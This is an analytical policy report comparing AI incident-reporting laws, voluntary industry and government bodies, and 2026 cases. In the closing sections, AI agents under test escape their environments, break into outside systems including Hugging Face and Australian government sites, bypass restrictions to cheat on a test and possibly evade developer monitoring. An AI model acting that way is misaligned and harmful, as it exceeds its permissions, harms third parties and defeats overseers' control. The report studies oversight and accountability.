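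Signatories should also update the authorities at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Code calls for the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and a root cause analysis, so a European report should be more useful for preventing a repeat than one that meets only the American minimum.

Providers covered by Article 55 must comply with it whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Those that do not sign must show by other means that they meet their obligations. Meta, for example, declined to sign in 2025 but still has to comply with the article wherever it applies to Meta's models.

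Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach that affects people in several member states.

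These duties will have little practical effect for at least another year. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 |
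|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | As California | As California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What is reportable | Four categories of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four | Serious incidents | Serious incidents |
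| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate limit | No separate limit |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authority |
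| Who else may see it | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal and state agencies | National authorities | European Commission; rights bodies in some cases |
| What the recipient may do | Review, pass on, summarise yearly | The same, and write further rules | Review, pass on, summarise yearly; the attorney general can sue | Demand information, evaluate, restrict or recall a model | Order corrective action, withdrawal or recall |
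| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

### Where a report goes next

A developer that operates in California, Illinois and New York may have to report the same incident to each state. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Illinois has nearly the same rule. New York's office may send reports to any other governmental entity and has to consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

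None of the three laws requires an agency to alert other developers. A company that runs a similar model may learn of another company's failure only from the agency's annual report, which must be anonymised and aggregated. Those reports start in January 2027 in California, in January 2028 in New York and by January 2029 in Illinois. If a state receives only two or three incident reports in a year, removing every detail that could identify a developer may also remove the details that engineers need. The laws leave agencies to decide whether to share more in other ways.

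Each state exempts the reports from disclosure under its public records law, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them on request. But none of the three reporting provisions stops officials from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois, every report goes directly to the attorney general, who alone can sue for penalties under the Act.

All three states have planned for a federal system. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers may satisfy some state duties by meeting federal standards that are substantially equivalent. In California the process has three steps:

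1. Cal OES adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter.
2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it will comply by that route.
3. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as compliance with California's reporting duty, and failing to meet it counts as a violation of California law.

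Cal OES can designate federal guidance that developers may choose to follow instead of the ordinary state duty. A developer that made this choice could face a California penalty for violating the guidance, even though the guidance is not binding by itself. The developer could later revoke its choice and return to the state duty.

The federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state could fail to learn of incidents at companies that choose to comply through that standard. New York avoids the problem by requiring developers to send its office a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. Illinois will accept a federal regime only if it includes independent audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting. Illinois' own compulsory audits, which begin in 2028, check compliance with the section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, but they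 don't directly check whether a developer has reported every incident it should have.

A federal law could well meet the states' test on substance. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the frontier model provisions in the draft Great American AI Act, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, closely matched the three state laws. But the FRONTIER Act would also restrict what states can require, so Congress could narrow the states' role rather than work alongside the states.

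The European system is more clearly centralised. Reports on general-purpose models go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Reports on high-risk systems go first to the authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority must immediately notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

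A single incident can still be split across two reports. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on another company's general-purpose model, and a flaw in the model causes the tool to reject applicants unlawfully. Once both duties apply, the tool's maker would report to a national authority, and the model's maker might have to report to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission could then compare the two reports, if someone recognised that they described the same failure. No single US agency is in a position to make that comparison.

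### What officials can do with a report

SB 53's reporting section requires Cal OES to review developers' reports, but gives it no power to demand further information, inspect a company's records or halt a model. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty. New York's new office can do more because it can write rules, which MultiState points out may include additional reporting or publication requirements. If a new kind of incident emerged, New York's regulator could try to cover it by regulation, whereas California would need to change its law.

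The AI Office has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall a model.

The financial penalties differ just as sharply. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, and 0.005% for one that earns $20 billion. New York originally set its maximum fine at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It cut these to $1 million and $3 million to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

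The invented company from earlier faces a net cost of $18 million if it reports, and a 30% chance of losing $30 million, plus any fine, if it stays silent. If its annual revenue is $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

| Maximum fine | Expected cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California) | 0.3 × (30 + 1) = $9.3 million | Stay silent |
| $3 million (New York or Illinois, repeat violation) | 0.3 × (30 + 3) = $9.9 million | Stay silent |
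| $600 million (EU) | 0.3 × (30 + 600) = $189 million | Report |

Under the EU's maximum fine of $630 million, the company would report even if the chance of discovery were 3%, because the expected fine would be $18.9 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company may also obey a law because its staff and investors expect it to. But the American fines alone would not change this company's decision.

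The other weak point is detecting violations. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers, but an employee must still know about the incident and be willing to come forward.

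Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe SB 53 more favourably, as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that under this approach, government trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, but verifies their claims. They regard this as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules.

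Their report also accepts that California must do more to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It treats the method for sorting incident reports by urgency as one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. Some contributors have since taken jobs at organisations with a stake in the outcome, including one at Cal OES and another at Anthropic.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason to let companies choose their safety methods, but a weaker defence of the present reporting threshold, which is also a fixed rule and can become outdated.

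### The enforcement record to December 2026

One public allegation under SB 53 concerned a company's safety framework rather than a failure to report an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law's requirement that large developers follow the frameworks they publish. The group said OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required the extra safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods.

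The dispute shows a difficulty in enforcing promises that companies write for themselves. The California State Assembly's analysis explains that SB 53 sets no standard for a framework and requires developers only to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A vague framework is therefore harder to violate than a precise one. The duty to report incidents avoids this problem because the state defined what counts as an incident, although phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" are also open to argument.

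Neither Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' summary of SB 53's first year nor the governor's announcement of proposed changes in November mentions a fine, a lawsuit or a formal request for information under the law. This is only weak evidence that none occurred, since an attorney general can investigate without announcing it. New York and Illinois have no enforcement record because their laws have not yet taken effect.

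The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also request information privately, so the number of public cases will understate how often it uses its powers.

California has not yet had to publish a count of incidents because its duty to produce an annual report begins on 1 January 2027. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the page through which developers and the public file reports, gave no totals in May 2026. The law calls for the annual report to include information about incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so the total will not show how complete the reporting is.

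California's government has already decided that the definition is too narrow. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes that would add loss-of-control incidents, such as the July attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The recommendations followed on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

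*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes Newsom's package as recommendations for legislation, so the package does not yet change what developers must report. CalMatters reported in September that Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session on the subject.

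## How do the voluntary AI bodies decide, and what do they ask of members?

The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union leave out many developers and most near misses. Several voluntary bodies address some of these gaps. Some bring together governments, and others bring together companies. Depending on the body, the work is agreeing on test methods, warning rivals about flaws, pooling incident reports, or checking a company's own controls.

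### An international network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a December 2025 meeting in San Diego, the members dropped "safety" from the name and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also describes a narrower job, since governments can agree on how to measure what a model can do even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

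The coordinator leads the drafting of shared guidance. The Network's published descriptions of the role don't give the coordinator power to order another institute to run a test, hand over results or adopt a method. The members write down what they agree on and list the rest as open questions. In San Diego, for example, the participants could not agree on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, so they listed that as an open question.

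The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* in February 2026. It lists eight areas of agreement and five open questions, and the two lists often cover the same subjects.

| Subject | What members agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a test | Evaluators should state it before they start | Whether to begin from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing measured could lead to harm |
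| Openness | Evaluators should explain their methods so that others can repeat the test | Which information to withhold because it could help someone misuse a model |
| Reports | Evaluators should describe each test separately and make the main findings easy to understand | How flexible a report template should be |
| Limited resources | Evaluators should check the quality of their results even when money is short | Which measurements to put first |
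| What to test | Evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models | How to test a whole system |

The members also agreed that evaluators should estimate their uncertainty, consider different languages and cultures, and decide whether to measure a model's best or ordinary performance. A careful evaluator would probably accept all of this anyway, but a buyer or regulator can use the list to check what an evaluator's report is missing.

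Every item on the list concerns how to test. The members did not settle which models an institute should test, whether a developer must give it access, or what result should delay a release. Those are the decisions that would impose a burden on a developer or a government, and any member could have blocked agreement on them.

Agreement by consensus doesn't give every member the same influence. A member that arrives with a finished draft has an advantage over one that can only comment on it. The US member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the Network's agreement a "preliminary consensus" that reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. It also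 says CAISI will keep advocating for American interests in the Network.

The Network's first best-practice document is based on the same American draft. Members completed it in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The document advises third-party evaluators on choosing, setting up and running automated tests of language models, and on finding errors. In these tests, software, often another language model, grades the answers. The recommendations include comparing the automatic grades with human judgements on a sample of answers, and keeping test questions private where possible, since a model trained on them may score higher than it should.

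Under the Network's guidance on comparing results, institutes should grade answers in the same way, but each may choose prompts that suit its purpose if it records what it changed and why. Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 200 questions. One uses a plain prompt, and the model gets 80 right (40%). The other tries several prompts to draw out the model's best work, and the model gets 130 right (65%). Both could follow the guidance and still report these different scores, but a reader could use their records to work out why the scores differ.

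The document leaves out several kinds of evaluation:

- red-teaming
- tests of AI agents
- tests that need expert judges
- tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task
- "open-world" evaluations, a newer and less settled field

It also leaves out how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it exactly, get the same score and disagree about whether the model is safe. The omission of agents matters most, given that agents left their test environments in 2026. Many of the document's practices apply to agents too, and it refers evaluators to other guidance for the rest. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

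Three institutes have published their own answers to some of the open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except for details such as data on chemical or biological weapons. France's advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. It advised them to then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. Publishing separately let the three institutes move faster than the group, but their answers don't commit the other members.

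An evaluator can ignore the Network's guidance without penalty, but similar standards may still bind it through the EU's Code of Practice. The guidance notes that the Code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they claim to measure. A developer that relies on the Code to show compliance with the AI Act therefore has a legal reason to want tests that meet these standards.

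### Warnings between rival developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025, and the Forum's *Progress Update* describes the protocols that followed. Members can tell one another about flaws in frontier models, including jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). The exchange focuses on threats to public safety, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

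Information sharing differs from incident reporting, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines as formally notifying a designated government body. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and can include companies, researchers, governments and civil society groups. A developer may also brief a government agency, but the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes such exchanges as voluntary and shaped by mutual agreement about what is useful to share.

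Suppose a member company finds a prompt that makes its model give detailed advice on growing a dangerous virus. It can send the prompt to the Forum's other members, who can try it on their own models the same day. This exchange fills a gap, because none of the three American state laws requires an agency to pass on such a warning. But the company doesn't have to say whether anyone used the prompt to do harm, nobody has to tell a regulator, and developers outside the Forum might not find out.

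The Forum is a private association with no statutory power over its members. Members could criticise or exclude a company that kept an important flaw to itself, but only if they found out. Outsiders are in a worse position, because to judge how complete the sharing is, they would need to know both how many flaws the companies found and how many they shared.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

A newer proposal comes much closer to incident reporting. In July 2026, days after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the chip maker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that develops and shares AI security tools. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, has run the alliance since September. On 4 August, participants published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits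 the draft to contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members.

Members of SAFE would agree to report three kinds of event, which Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out:

1. An AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without permission.
2. An AI system breaches confidential information.
3. An AI system goes on probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission to do so.

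They would also report certain near misses. None of the three events has to involve an injury, a death or a minimum amount of damage, so the threshold is much lower than in the American state laws. The draft also states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company whose agent broke into a real network while treating it as a simulation would still have to report.

The draft sets several deadlines, and Cybersecurity Dive reports another for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. The dates below assume that a company discovers an incident on Thursday 1 October 2026 and that every period runs from discovery.

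| Step | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible | No fixed date |
| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours | 4 October |
| Send a confidential first report to SAFE | Four business days | 7 October |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days | 31 October |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 30 December |

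The confidential report would arrive later than a report under New York or Illinois law but well before California's 15-day limit. The public report has no equivalent in those laws, which keep developers' reports confidential. It is also the easiest step to put off, because security, legal and investigative constraints can justify a delay.

Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the agent's prompts, its use of tools and the permissions it held. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared these records to an aircraft's flight recorder. The records could make SAFE's reports more reliable than the "short and plain statement" that satisfies the state laws, since analysts could check a company's account against the agent's logs. SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them.

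The draft calls for an independent governance structure that represents different parts of the industry, so that no single company controls the findings. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers". That may reassure companies that fear having a regulator present, but it also means that SAFE would have no authority of its own to fall back on if members ignored it.

The draft's wording is firm, but a company can avoid every duty in it by not joining. The Linux Foundation describes the aim as shared learning, with no emphasis on blame or enforcement. A member that missed a deadline would risk its reputation within the group, and perhaps its membership, but would not be fined.

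A member that did report would have little protection. Axios found no formal safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields a company from legal consequences when it voluntarily discloses a problem. SAFE's designers modelled it on NASA's confidential aviation reporting system, but they cannot copy protections that depend on a government agency. A private body can promise to keep a report confidential, but it cannot stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy, or a customer from suing once the public report appears.

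Without a fine, staying silent would cost the invented company from earlier an expected $9 million, while reporting would cost a net $18 million. SAFE adds no fine and removes no lawsuits, so with the other figures unchanged, reporting would be cheaper only if its benefit rose from $2 million to more than $11 million. SAFE could also make reporting the cheaper choice by making discovery more likely, since cloud providers, researchers and victims could report the same event.

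The alliance expects companies to take part anyway, because cybersecurity firms already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback". But the comparison with cybersecurity is not close, because firms sharing threat intelligence usually describe what an outside attacker did, while a company filing a SAFE report would often be describing its own mistake.

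Membership is the larger problem. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported that the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies in October, including Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. The alliance could therefore have many members and still cover few of the incidents at the companies that build the most capable models. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said the Linux Foundation had yet to vet hundreds of companies. He conceded that commercial interests would lead some companies to ask whether sharing was good for them.

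Reports from victims could make up part of the shortfall. Hugging Face belongs to the alliance, so it could tell SAFE about an attack by a non-member's agents. But a victim sees only what happened on its own systems, and the agent's instructions and logs would stay with the developer.

SAFE has produced a proposal but has not published any findings. In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed the proposal as a request for comments, and it appears to have remained a draft since.

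### A common form from the OECD

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that normally acts by mutual agreement, has written a common reporting framework for AI incidents that describes what a report should contain. Governments and companies can choose whether to adopt it, and the framework by itself does not require anyone to file a report.

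The OECD framework could become more influential through standards bodies. *When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that ETSI, which writes European telecommunications standards, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are considering building on it. Their standards are normally voluntary too, but a law or a customer's contract can require companies to use them. If that happened with a standard built on the framework, the framework would have consequences that the OECD itself cannot impose.

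According to the article, the framework collects too little of the information cybersecurity teams need, which is an obstacle to wider use. The article distinguishes accidental AI incidents from security incidents, which an attacker causes on purpose. In one accidental case, a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and British officials fined a person who had nothing to do with it. An engineer investigating that error needs to know about the camera and its software, while someone responding to an attack needs to know how the attacker got in and which other systems have the same weakness.

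An AI agent that breaks into a company's network without human instructions fits neither category well. The victim has suffered a cyberattack, but the agent's developer may regard the break-in as an accident. If they file under different headings, a shared database could count one event twice or fail to link the two reports. SAFE's rule that intent does not matter partly avoids this problem, and a revised OECD form could do the same by recording what the system did separately from why.

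A common form mainly improves reliability, by making reports easier to compare. It may improve completeness a little, if it simplifies reporting for companies that once found it confusing, but it will not make a company report an incident it has decided to hide.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the text's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes the approach as self-regulation. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company can break it without legal penalty.

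Unlike SAFE, the accord has most of the leading American frontier developers among its members. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that each company promises to set up:

- **Technical controls.** The company monitors what its models can do during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not enter other systems in unintended ways.
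- **An internal team.** Its staff check whether the controls work and see that the company repairs any faults.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This party makes its own assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board.** The committee receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and oversees repairs.

These four layers pass information about a failure upwards within one company, but not to the government, victims or other signatories. The accord could still improve incident reporting indirectly, because a company that monitors its models more closely will notice more incidents and have more to report under other rules.

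The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This is the shared part of the arrangement, and it works only if each company consents. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. If one auditor approves a company's controls after reading its policies and another only after trying to break them, the two approvals will mean different things.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it owns. Reuters reported the following commitments, citing a White House statement.

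| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting controls in place, including controls that keep models out of other systems |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

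These dates make the accord easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But companies may hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors could start without agreed standards to apply. The last commitment is weaker than the others, because a company that tries and fails to convene its committee has still met it.

No outside authority is responsible for acting if a company misses a deadline. The administration could criticise the company publicly, and its customers or investors might too. A promise could also gain legal force in California, where a signatory that copied the accord's controls into its published safety framework could face a penalty for ignoring them. A cautious company might therefore leave those controls out of its framework.

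Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the signatories, want to set up an independent standards authority by early 2027 as a more permanent arrangement, according to a report in The Information that ETV Bharat (2026) summarised in Hindi.

### Coordination between agencies of one government

Government agencies can find it as hard to work together as companies do. In the US, knowledge of nuclear weapons, disease and cyberattacks is spread across several agencies, and the office that tests AI models does not control the others. In November 2024, that office, the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025), set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring the agencies together.

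The institute chaired the Taskforce, whose first members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Their mandate was to test advanced models jointly for national security dangers, develop new tests, and share experts and equipment. A company that gave the government access to a model could in principle have nuclear and cybersecurity specialists examine it in one exercise.

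The institute chaired the Taskforce but had no authority over its members. As an office within the Commerce Department, it could not order an Energy Department laboratory to run a test or the Defense Department to release a classified finding. Each agency kept its own budget, secrecy rules and chain of command. The Taskforce also gave its members no new power over developers, so they still needed a company's agreement for access wherever they had needed it before.

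Unlike the ten governments in the international Network, however, agencies have a common superior, the President, who can settle disagreements between them or put one in charge. Trump's executive order of June 2026 did this for a related problem. It directed the Treasury to work with other agencies to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, as EY explains. In October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

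It is unclear whether the TRAINS Taskforce is still active or how its work would fit with the new force's. The Taskforce dealt with testing models for danger, while the new force has a broad brief that includes American leadership. If the new force took over testing, the agencies might settle their disputes faster, but the people judging a model's risks would answer to an official who is also responsible for keeping American AI companies ahead.

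## What was reported after AI agents entered outside systems in 2026, and under which duty?

SAFE and the White House Accord both came too late to govern the incidents of summer 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later disclosed other cases in which their models had entered systems without permission. The public learned of these incidents from the companies, a victim and the press. As far as is publicly known, none came to light through a report required by an AI law.

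### What Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion on its own, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out and told the public within a day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, notes OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Reporting laws generally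 assume that the developer knows about an incident first, but by OpenAI's account it had to hear from the victim.

OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble, however. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) describes the state's allegation that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents looking for vulnerabilities inside the test environment. OpenAI took this for part of the evaluation and kept the tests running. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Either sign could have led OpenAI to look harder, though the attack itself had not happened yet.

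It is also unclear when any government found out. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, but the statement, as relayed by KQED, doesn't include a date or the name of any agency.

### The other cases

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) traces the evaluations back to April. Meta disclosed a similar case soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Google had disclosed nothing comparable by late July. In November, KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) still listed only Anthropic and Meta as other companies with such incidents, though the list may not be complete.

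Reuters reported another case in September. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had previously disclosed.

OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to the complaint summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI notified four Australian government bodies. Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, is one of the services concerned.

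Those notices came out of a much larger review. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) explains that the figure of more than 100 organisations covers notices sent by 26 September. OpenAI calls the behaviour "misaligned agent activity", which can include activity much less serious than a break-in, so the figure is not a count of hacked organisations.

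The table brings these cases together. A dash marks a date or fact that the accounts above do not give.

| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Government told | Public told | First to disclose | Covered by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July; earlier warning signs | Found it itself by 16 July | Yes, but no date | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | No, according to the state |
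| OpenAI and Australian government sites, including Medicare | June | – | By 26 September | By 26 September, as the affected party | By mid-November at the latest | – | No public decision |
| OpenAI and a German website | May | – | – | – | Early September | Reuters | No |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | – | – | – | 30 July | Anthropic | No |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | Late July or August | Meta | No |
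| Google | No case disclosed by late July | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI and more than 100 organisations | Various | During its review | By 26 September | – | By 2 October | OpenAI, for the total | Depends on the incident |

Only the Hugging Face case has enough dates to separate how long OpenAI took to find out about the incident from how long it then took to disclose it. The dates for the other cases give, at best, the total time between the incident and its disclosure.

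| Interval | Delay |
|---|---|
| Start of the Hugging Face attack to Hugging Face's announcement | 5 days |
| Start of the attack to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days |
| OpenAI's discovery to its announcement | 1 day |
| Alert of 27 June to OpenAI's announcement | 24 days |
| Earliest Anthropic incident to Anthropic's announcement | 91 to 120 days |
| German website incident to Reuters' report | At least 96 days |
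| Australian incidents to OpenAI's notices | At most 117 days |

The long delays may mean that a company noticed an incident late, not that it withheld what it knew. Anthropic, for instance, may have discovered its April incident only in July and disclosed it soon after. A law that sets a deadline from discovery would not shorten that kind of delay. OpenAI disclosed one later incident fairly quickly. An agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, and five days later the company announced a pause in training and evaluation of its most advanced models.

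### The Hugging Face breach under SB 53

California's law required OpenAI to report the breach only if it fit one of four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine these categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. They conclude that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

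| Category in SB 53 | Hugging Face breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injury | Not met |
| A catastrophic risk that materialises | No mass casualties; damage far below $1 billion | Not met |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | Not met |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Depends on three contested elements | Unclear |

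The fourth category first requires that the model used deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena think this is possible, because the agents bypassed restrictions to cheat on a test. But the agents might have just used every available means to finish the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

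The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads this condition as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording of the law supports them. OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill inside a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would deceive the company and attack a third party.

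The last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena point out that the breach caused limited financial loss and no injury, far less than the mass deaths or billion-dollar damage that the law addresses. Almost any gain in a model's abilities raises the risk somewhat, so "materially" must exclude some increases. However, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The company described it as evidence that capable agents can now work round technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. A regulator could quote that statement to argue that the breach revealed a greater catastrophic risk.

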